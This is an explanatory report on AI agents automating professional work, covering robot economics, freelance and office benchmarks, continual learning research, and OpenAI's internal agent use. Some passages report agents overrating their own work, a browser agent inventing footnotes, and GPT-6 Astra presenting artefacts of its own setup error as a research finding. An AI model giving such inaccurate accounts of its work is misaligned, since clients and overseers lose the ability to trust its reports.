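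At that rate, a robot working 300 days a year for three years would do the equivalent of 4,500 hours of human work. Rivière and Denain give a price of $130,000 for Figure's humanoid, which comes to about $29 an hour before repairs, electricity and supervision. A $20,000 robot would cost about $4.40 an hour if it withstood such heavy use. Many employers would find $29 an hour too expensive, but $4.40 is far below a cleaner's wage in a rich country.

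Price explains little about why homes have no general robots. Rivière and Denain think that a robot able to do laundry and cleaning with more than 90 percent reliability could find a large market at around $20,000. People already buy robot vacuum cleaners that do only one chore, and companies already sell a humanoid body for about $20,000, but no robot on sale can yet do both laundry and cleaning that reliably.

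Battery life is more an inconvenience than a barrier. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, and wheeled ones for 10 to 20 hours. A household robot can recharge between chores, although a robot on a building site might have nowhere to plug in. Hands limit robots more than batteries do, but less than their simple appearance suggests. The robots in the π0.7 experiments could peel vegetables and make espresso with simple two-jawed grippers. In the dishwasher demonstration that Rivière and Denain consider the most complete, Figure's robot handled plates, bowls and glasses, but not small cutlery.

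Safety could keep even a skilful humanoid out of many workplaces. Under the main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, firms must keep people away from a moving arm or limit its speed and force when someone comes close. An emergency stop usually makes a fixed arm safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on the person who pressed the button. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot, which would be impossible in most kitchens.

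In 2025 an international committee was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. A firm might reasonably wait for the standard before letting even capable humanoids work beside its staff. But that would not explain the lack of general-purpose robots with wheels, which don't have to balance on two legs. Physical Intelligence uses wheeled robots in its household experiments, and they still fail too often at unfamiliar tasks to work unsupervised.

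## Reasoning work: how models do on whole projects outside the workplace

A lot of professional work happens entirely on a computer, so clumsy grippers and short battery life can't explain why a machine fails at it. Researchers can test models on this work outside the workplace. They give a model the brief and files that a client once gave a freelancer, leave it to work alone, and ask people whether the client would have accepted the result. The model can attempt the project without a licensing board's approval, a departmental reorganisation or a connection to a firm's ageing software.

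In the Bayes' rule calculation, f was the chance that frictions alone would have kept a capable machine from doing the work. In a test like this, f is close to zero. Cost also matters less, because the researchers pay for the attempt whether or not a client would. So if a model fails a fair test, either it lacks an ability or its scaffold, the software around it, keeps it from using one it has. Success is harder to interpret, because a model may do well when everything it needs is in one folder and still be unable to do the job the project came from.

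### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, released a test of this kind in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding a few from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, data analysis and video games.

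Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to carry it out and the professional's finished work. The professionals took 28.9 hours per project on average, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The average price was $633 and the median $200.

Three people judge each result by comparing it with the professional's and deciding whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority rate the machine's result at least as good as the professional's. The judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but this is little evidence of how well they judge close cases, because two judges who each accepted 3 percent of the results at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time.

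In October 2025, the best of the six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or 6 projects out of 240. Those six were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, which is less than half the average price of a project. Many of the failures were crude. About 36 percent of the results were incomplete, and nearly 18 percent had faults such as corrupt or empty files. Agents delivered 8 seconds of video when the brief asked for 8 minutes, and pictures of a house whose design changed from one angle to the next. They did best at editing sound, making images, writing reports and building interactive charts that required only code.

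Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents' inability to check and fix their own work, especially when checking meant playing a game or inspecting a building from several sides. But the first agents also worked under conditions in which few freelancers would have done well. According to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), these agents had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software installed.

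### A sixfold rise in nine months

By July 2026 the best automation rate had risen from 4.2 percent to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the new record, and Claude Opus 4.6 had held the previous one. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent.

An earlier announcement put Fable 5 at 16.1 percent. That figure probably left out four projects that the model had not completed, since 38 successes out of 236 projects is 16.1 percent and 38 out of all 240 is 15.8 percent. The correction is much smaller than the statistical uncertainty. With 240 projects, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 21 percent.

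The agents' setup had improved a great deal by then. Each model ran in its own developer's coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs for drawing, 3D modelling, video and sound. It could operate the desktop by clicking and typing, and had up to 24 hours for each project, with a powerful graphics chip if the work required one. The spending limit was $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

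The Center for AI Safety also added a "worker-critic loop". After the worker agent finishes, a separate critic agent opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

Better scaffolds therefore account for some of the rise, but better models probably account for more. Brand and Burnham report that the testers had already extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed only about 4 percent of the projects. In July, Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of scaffold. To separate the two causes properly, the testers would have to rerun the 2025 models with the critic and the longer time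 limit.

The rise may also look more abrupt than the underlying progress. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues had judges compare pairs of machine results, and newer models generally did better even though nearly all the results failed. A result that improves from terrible to almost acceptable adds nothing to the automation rate. Once many results are just below the pass mark, a small improvement can push a lot of them over it.

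Many of Fable 5's results are still in that region. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise, which is pointed at both ends. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded. A jeweller would have rejected it, although it might have saved them some time.

The cost view also has some force here, despite the researchers' willingness to pay. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost

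240 × $150 / 38 ≈ $950,

compared with the average of $633 that the professionals charged. Most attempts cost less than the limit, and a sensible client would not give the model projects it was almost certain to fail. But the client would also have to check the results, because 84 percent of them were not good enough.

Developers have released stronger models since July, so 15.8 percent is probably too low for December 2026. Agents have also become better at using ordinary software, which the Center for AI Safety identified as their weakest point. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7 percent for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about half as long per task.

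### Why longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizons are based on the finding that models fail more often on longer tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

This is probably because METR tests mostly software work, while the freelance projects differ so much in kind that the time a project takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. A skilled person can transcribe a tune from a recording or test a fast-moving video game for faults fairly quickly, but models can't yet do either reliably. A digital illustration might take a person hours, and a current model can finish one in minutes.

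Such differences could hide a real effect of length. Suppose most short projects were music transcriptions, on which models always failed, and most long ones were websites, on which they succeeded 30 percent of the time. Success would then rise with length overall, even if long websites were harder than short ones. The index has only 38 successes across 23 fields, too few to rule this out.

A model with a 27-hour horizon on METR's software tasks will therefore not necessarily complete half of all 27-hour projects in architecture or animation. Employers also cannot assume that a model will handle the quick parts of a job before the slow ones.

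### When software does the judging

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the machine's work. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until it passed about 3 percent of the results from four older models, which matched the human verdicts. It then tested the judge on two models it had not used for the adjustment.

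| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The automated judge accepted 45 of Opus 4.8's 240 results, while people accepted 20, so at least 25 of the judge's acceptances were wrong.

The Center's explanation is that judging a project requires much the same skills as doing it. In one architecture project, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around to find these flaws, and agents are bad at operating such programs.

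This also suggests why the judge had seemed accurate at first. Older models often failed in ways that software can easily detect, such as an empty file or a missing video. Newer models more often produce something that looks finished, so a judge that relies on appearances becomes less accurate as the work improves.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help researchers follow progress. It would be much less useful to a firm that wanted to stop paying people to check the work. The critic in the worker-critic loop probably has a similar weakness. It can send back an incomplete video, but it may approve a convincing fake.

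Outsiders can't easily check the human judges either, because the testers withhold 230 of the 240 projects to keep the answers out of training data. *Remote Labor Index*, an entry in Epoch AI's catalogue of benchmarks, gives the index the verdict "Not enough info".

### Why other tests give much higher scores

Models score far higher on OpenAI's GDPval, whose expert-written tasks cover 44 occupations. They also do better on APEX-Agents, a test from the recruitment company Mercor that covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT FutureTech, reports high scores too, based on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and over 60,000 ratings from people experienced in the work.

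| Test | Output | Time a person needs | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly images, video, sound and 3D models | 29 hours | At least as good as the professional's work | 4% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Mostly short written answers | 2 hours | Meets a list of criteria | 30% (February 2026) |
| GDPval | Mostly office documents | 7 hours | At least as good as the expert's work | 74% (February 2026) |
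| MIT FutureTech | Text | About 1.5 hours | Minimally sufficient quality | Over 70% (third quarter of 2025) |

These gaps appear even with the same model. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on 71 percent of GDPval tasks but completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects. Models also do much better on GDPval tasks than on those in APEX-Agents, even though the GDPval tasks take more than three times as long, so task length doesn't explain the pattern.

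The type of output tested explains a good deal of models' low scores on the Remote Labor Index. The index includes only work that judges can look at or listen to in a web browser, so it is weighted heavily towards pictures, animation and music, and leaves out most back-end programming. Models are generally weaker with images and sound than with text. A low score is therefore good evidence that models can't replace an animator, but it isn't good evidence that they can't replace someone who writes reports.

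It also matters whether the model has to find the relevant information itself. In GDPval, the experts supply the instructions and any files the model needs. For one task, the model has to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and it is given the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices. APEX-Agents places the relevant documents among unfinished projects and files about other clients, so the model has to work out which ones it needs. This is closer to an ordinary office, but Mercor also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham couldn't tell whether that had made the tasks unrepresentative.

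The Remote Labor Index is also more realistic because clients commissioned and paid for most of the work. An expert who invents a task for a test may leave out some of the awkward details. About 5 percent of GDPval tasks have become easier since they were written. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

The tests also have different pass marks. A minimally sufficient memo would pass in the MIT study but fail GDPval if it was worse than an expert's. At the MIT standard, models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues found that models improved gradually across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. If the trend continues, they expect models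 to complete most text tasks to this standard 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. Many employers require more than minimally sufficient work, so models may not be able to do whole jobs until later.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law, where they expect the best models to matter most. They argue that many other tasks already "can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". Choosing tasks this way is reasonable for comparing expensive models, but a test that leaves out work because it isn't worth automating can't establish whether machines can do it.

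Brand and Burnham expect that even models with perfect scores on the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and GDPval would change jobs more than eliminate them. Professionals would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. That seems right for GDPval, where someone has already decided what to do. It is less clear for freelance work, because a client who can describe a project and judge the result might not need a freelancer.

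### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own staff

Staff at Epoch AI have tested models on their own work, which lets them include details that a standard benchmark would remove. In the first attempt, in February, researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his tasks, and they failed all of them (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026).

Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty adjustable settings. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. After about forty comments over two rounds, an article drafted by Claude Opus 4.5 still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. For the remaining task, ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, had to copy a finished article into the newsletter platform Substack. It copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point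 its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho found the copying tedious rather than difficult. He gave agents only a 10 percent chance of doing it alone by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by the middle of 2028.

Epoch AI ran a larger test in October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and roughly the information a new employee would receive. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

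In *We tried to automate Epoch*, by Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), the best models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, whose work met about 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it, so the score is not the share of jobs that the models could do. The criteria that the models met may also have been the easier ones.

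In one of the research tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how many tokens those models could use too low, so 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the limit, raised it and run the experiment again.

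The experiment ran and produced data, so an automatic check for crashes or missing files might have passed it. GPT-6 Astra presumably had the technical skill to change one number, but lacked the judgement to check whether a surprising result came from the models or from its own mistake. In general, models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to decide what would be informative. In the graphic-design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's charts but still produced one with far too much information.

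Models already do some of Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for comparing models, but it makes the average score a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work models can do, because the average covers only the tasks that people still have to do.

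No model met the employee standard in Hong's November retest, which included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "Professional outputs that match industry standards". These accounts could both be true, since a model can match professionals on a well-specified document and still fail at a job with looser instructions. Epoch's staff might also be strict judges of a machine that could replace them, though they were willing to let it take over the charts.

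Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, was more impressed by Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that it is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He excludes most jobs from this claim because using a computer is only part of them. He adds that the model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. The misread pilot experiment is an example.

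### Errors in both directions

Tests like these can make models look more capable than they would be at work. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that requires dealing with a client or a team. When a brief was unclear or a file was missing, Mazeika and colleagues went back to the freelancer and fixed the problem before testing any model on the project. A working freelancer has to notice such problems and ask about them. An employee also has to know the firm's policies and remember what a colleague agreed with the client last month.

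But the lack of a client can also put the models at a disadvantage. A freelancer who isn't sure what a client wants can send a sketch and ask, while a model has to guess and submit its work once. The finished work that judges compare it with may already reflect a client's comments. Letting models ask questions too would show whether they failed because they couldn't do the work or because they misunderstood the request.

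Poor tools can also hide ability. The testers used Linux desktops, which do not run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use free alternatives. In some of the early tests, the scaffold pushed agents to make videos with Google's Veo 3, which often garbled written words, and the agents were blamed for the errors. APEX-Agents gave its models 79 tools, many of which only repackaged standard programming tools that were probably more familiar to the models. Brand and Burnham suspect that an ordinary coding agent would have scored higher.

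The human standard is also higher than it looks, because the freelancers chose which past projects to sell and probably didn't choose their worst. Even a competent freelancer in the same field who repeated these projects would score less than 100 percent, because judges would sometimes prefer the original.

No single person could do all 240 projects, either. An architect would fail most of the music and animation projects, and might well score below 15.8 percent overall. To judge whether a model could replace the architect, we would need its success rate on architecture projects alone, which could be far above or below its overall rate.

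## Whether replacing a worker requires learning on the job

Each of the freelance projects started from scratch, with no knowledge carried over from earlier work for the client. An architect on a firm's staff does dozens of projects for the same few clients, and learns along the way that one of them hates spiral staircases and that the planning office rejects any drawing without a north arrow. If much of a worker's value comes from learning such things, a model that doesn't learn them could match a newcomer on every project in a test and still not be worth employing.

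Patel thinks people keep their office jobs largely because they can learn at work, and he blames AI's slow spread through firms on its lack of this ability. Researchers call it continual learning, which means acquiring lasting skill and knowledge from experience after deployment. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel says he spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small jobs for his show, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rates the results five out of ten. His human editors became very good by noticing what he and his audience liked, but the models never improved. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone to a line of students who each get one attempt and then leave, so the next student has only written notes to learn from.

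### A dot on a slide

Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook image classification problem and that training a model to do it would be easy.

Patel objects that such a model would suit only one laboratory's way of preparing slides. The biologist also makes many other small judgements, which change from day to day, and each would need its own training programme.

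Suppose her job consists of a hundred small tasks that each take five minutes a day, and her time costs $50 an hour. Over 240 working days, each task takes 20 hours and costs $1,000. If collecting examples and training a classifier for one task costs $5,000, the laboratory gets its money back after five years, provided it never changes its stain or microscope. Classifiers for all hundred tasks would cost $500,000 and replace someone who costs $100,000 a year. A new biologist could learn about the dots from a colleague in an afternoon.

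The example is weaker now than it was at that dinner, because a laboratory, like the manufacturer with its catalogue of parts, can show a general model a few labelled pictures instead of training a classifier. Patel's argument is more persuasive for work such as choosing clips, where an editor takes months to develop judgement.

### What AI companies pay for

AI companies buy practice environments, simulated settings where a model repeatedly attempts tasks in a web browser or builds financial models in Excel, and a training procedure rewards its successes. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. Patel also argues that this spending would be pointless if the companies expected their models to learn on the job soon.

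Some people answer that the practice will help create an automated AI researcher, which will then discover how machines can learn on the job. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for decades without success. He adds that an automated researcher wouldn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills.

The spending is reasonable evidence of what the companies expected over the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about the longer term, because a company could profit from selling Excel skills now even if it expected its models to teach themselves Excel in 2028. The spending could also help produce the ability that Patel says is missing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, suggested in reply to Patel that training in enough varied environments might produce agents that can work out an unfamiliar situation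 as they go, taking notes.

### Where a model can store what it learns

A model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers freeze the weights before release, so telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if feedback did change the weights, malicious users could easily teach the model to be racist.

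A model can still use information stored elsewhere. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a definition that covers both kinds of learning:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the scaffold's notes and other records, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that updates θ and s. In today's office products, θ usually stays fixed while s changes. Patel's critics mostly think that changing s can be enough.

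Stored information reaches the model through its context window, which is the text it can take in at once. For several models, this is one to two million tokens. Models can learn quickly within the window. When Patel wrote an essay with a model and rewrote its bad paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions after about four paragraphs, but it lost this understanding of his style when the session ended. Coding agents work past the limit on length by summarising their work and continuing from the summary. Patel found that Claude Code would then undo an improvement they had made together, because the summary left out the reason for it. Another method, retrieval, keeps records in a database and copies the relevant ones into the context when the model needs them.

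Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples, tends to overwrite old skills because the same weights hold both the old skills and the new ones. Researchers described this "catastrophic forgetting" in 1989. Low-rank adaptation reduces the problem by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
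|---|---|---|
| Long context | Every word of the recent work | Everything, when the session ends |
| Summary of a session | The main decisions | Details and reasons that the summary omits |
| Saved records with retrieval | Anything written down | Unrecorded know-how, and records the search misses |
| Low-rank adaptation | Old skills and a small adjustment | The capacity for a large new skill |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | New skills, within the model itself | Some old skills, unless the training includes old examples |

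Frequent small updates still face the trade-off. 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that, in the experience of Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small rounds of fine-tuning for one firm or task. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, changes the weights much less, so it preserves old skills better but adds little new knowledge.

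Google researchers have tried to avoid the trade-off with a design called Hope, in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in their context. An ordinary model forgot most of the first language when it learned the second. A version whose memory updated at three speeds did nearly as well on each language as a model that learned only that one. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such designs are probably just making models "forget a little bit less". The largest model the researchers built entirely on this design had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and they did not test whether it could learn new skills on the job.

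### Whether better records are enough

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel in 2025 that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thought AI companies did not need to copy how people learn, just as aircraft designers did not need to copy birds. He argued that models with longer contexts, better retrieval and more computing power would produce results that look like human learning. He pointed out that hardly anyone had collected all the relevant records of their job in a form that a model can read. He put everything he had published in his newsletter at about 500,000 tokens, which would already fit in some models' context, though he had not tried it. He expected models to seem to adapt rapidly by about 2027.

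In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Patel could save good examples of his rewriting and start every session with them, and that a programmer could record the reason for an improvement in a comment beside the code. Mowshowitz also thinks Patel underestimates how much it costs to train people, since many employees spend years bringing in less than they cost.

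These solutions answer Patel's own complaints well, because somebody could have saved most of the information his models lost. Saved examples can even convey some tacit knowledge, such as what makes a rewritten paragraph better, without anyone having to explain it. But Mowshowitz's solution requires Patel to notice what matters and choose the examples. His editors did that for themselves, so a firm that has to do it for a model is still doing part of the employee's job.

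Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, thinks models' learning differs from human learning in degree. In his view, models learn less from each example and are worse at judging whether they have done well, but they are improving at both. He suspects that simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would make models good at Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody has yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. He also doubts that learning is the main obstacle in most jobs. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work give this doubt some support, because one model failed by misinterpreting its own experiment, an error that had little to do with being unfamiliar with the workplace.

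### Copies that share their experience

What one copy of a model learns can be passed to all the others, an advantage that people lack. A developer can therefore teach a skill once and spread the cost over every customer. In June 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast described the bet that AI companies are making on this basis. Models may need about a million times as much data as people do during training, but the companies pay for that training once and use the result in billions of sessions. If models also learn well enough within each session, their weights may never need to change on the job.

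Patel accepts that it makes sense to train models once on common tools such as browsers. But he objects that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, which no developer can teach in advance.

Kokotajlo suggests that a large group of copies of an AI model could gather experience, identify which skills it lacked and build its own practice environments. The group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn faster. For a skill that takes a person six months to learn, it would need 500 years of experience, which 10,000 copies could gather in about 18 days.

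That works for skills that many workplaces share. But a biology laboratory that uses three copies would need about 167 years to gather as much experience of its own slides, because copies in other laboratories would be looking at different ones. Kokotajlo similarly concedes that copies couldn't learn to win a war by fighting a thousand different ones. Patel expects that the first 1,000 copies to work as consultants would learn a lot, but that the millionth would rarely see anything new.

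Cursor, which makes a code editor, already does something like this. O'Neill described how it tests its model every five hours and releases the new version only if it has improved. This can make the model better at programming for everyone, but it is not designed to teach the model why one customer's billing system has two databases.

### Experiments on repeated work

A high score on the tenth task may only mean that the model was good to begin with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore compared each system with itself. They gave it a series of related tasks with its memory intact, and then the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one. If a is its average score with memory, b its average without, and m the highest possible score, the share of the possible gain that it achieved is

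(a − b) / (m − b).

In one series, systems answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Its tables had cryptic names, and it recorded prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. Systems scored higher if they needed fewer trial queries. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, so some of what the systems had learned became wrong.

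Across six fields, the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in its context, achieved 25.4 percent of the possible gain. ACE, a more elaborate system that maintained a playbook of lessons, achieved 8.6 percent at about twice the cost. Systems often kept mistaken early conclusions after feedback contradicted them, and none learned the hidden patterns in a series of clinical studies.

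How a new employee would compare is unclear, because people may not be able to reach the highest possible score either. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard had no human results and still listed only models from the spring or earlier.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with strange hidden rules, so that models could not rely on what they already knew. In one game, a player is promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch, not for working hard. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. Models and students were scored over ten attempts at the hardest games and five at the rest.

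| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 without memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −1.1 |

Opus 5's best score was higher than the average best score of the top five students, so it probably learned these games better than a typical student. Almost all of its improvement depended on memory, although the version without memory also had a simpler scaffold. The top three students in each game recovered from setbacks better than the models did. After doing worse than on their previous attempt, these students set a personal best on the next attempt 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the models. The models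 more often repeated what had worked before.

The models could also apply a rule in new surroundings, to varying degrees. When Li and colleagues changed the characters or layout between attempts but kept the rules, Opus 5's improvement per attempt fell only from 4.1 to 3.5 points, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.9 to 2.2. This is impressive, but ten attempts at a text game require far less learning than six months in an office job.

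The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* are closer to office work. Professionals in 89 roles set its 120 series of five linked assignments. In one series, an engineer must compare two versions of a processor design, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the repairs to the older version, get them through a security review and write a list of known faults for customers. A system must satisfy every item on a checklist before it can go on to the next assignment, and the checklists average 27 items.

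The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 series. It could revise each failed assignment once after feedback. Revising raised the typical system's pass rate by 5.3 percentage points, but a system can correct one assignment without doing the next one better. The researchers did not repeat the test with the systems' memories wiped between series, so the results do not show how much the systems gained from experience.

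*The Agent's First Day* (2026) tested an even shorter period, giving models 50 simulated scenarios for trainees, each with two to six tasks. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded 35 percent of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since the results came out in January.

The longest record comes from much narrower systems, which predict when equipment needs maintenance. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, trained such models on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. Continual learning methods, which are designed to learn about new products without forgetting old ones, reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent compared with other approaches. Continual learning can therefore work over years when the task is fixed and the data arrive in a regular form.

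None of these experiments shows a general model making lasting gains close to those of a new employee. The game experiments come closest, but they cover only a few attempts. No experiment followed a model and a new employee over months at the same workplace.

### A missing ability, unfinished engineering or a cost

Some researchers expected the problem to be solved by now. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though he has an interest in saying this because he founded a company to build machines that keep learning. But he and Javed agree with Patel that the world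 is too complicated for developers to prepare a machine for it in advance.

Cost is an obstacle to giving each customer its own weights. AI companies save money by processing many customers' requests together, which is much harder if every customer has a different model. But a small set of added weights takes up no more storage than a short phone video. Firms also already pay more than $200,000 a year for a senior engineer, so some would pay for a private copy of a model that could learn their work as well as that engineer does. The lack of such a product is better explained by models' inability to learn this well than by the price of computing.

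Models already have some of that ability. They can learn unfamiliar rules from a few attempts, and newer models make better use of their notes. In its developer's tests on the card game Slay the Spire, keeping notes in files helped Claude Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Claude Opus 4.8. For jobs whose details fit in files, Lambert is probably right that most of the remaining work is engineering.

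Patel's case is stronger for jobs like his editors', where the worker has to notice, over months, things that nobody thought to record. In December 2025 he thought models might take another five to ten years to learn as well as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still argues that models are less useful at work because they learn poorly, although he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

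## What firms do when they are free to automate

AI companies will probably have to solve how models can learn on the job, and they would also be among the first to benefit. They understand the models better than any customer does, pay very high salaries for work the models might take over, and can use a new model before it goes on sale. Most of the frictions that slow automation at a hospital or a bank don't apply to them, so if people still do much of the work at these companies, friction is a poor explanation for it.

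### How OpenAI and Anthropic use their own agents

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed without human help 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The rise overstates the agents' improvement if researchers have learned which tasks suit agents, but understates it if they now trust agents with messier work.

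Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded an estimated 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete both without help about 20 percent of the time.

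An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. On the Remote Labor Index, an automated judge accepted more than twice as many results as people did, so OpenAI's estimates may also be too high. Research code is probably easier to judge than a redesigned bathroom, though, because it often produces a measurable result.

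OpenAI is willing to spend heavily on agents. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, or $576,000 over 240 working days, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher would rather lose 40 percent of the team's staff than lose the agents. That shows how useful the agents are to the other 60 percent, but it doesn't mean the agents could do the work without them.

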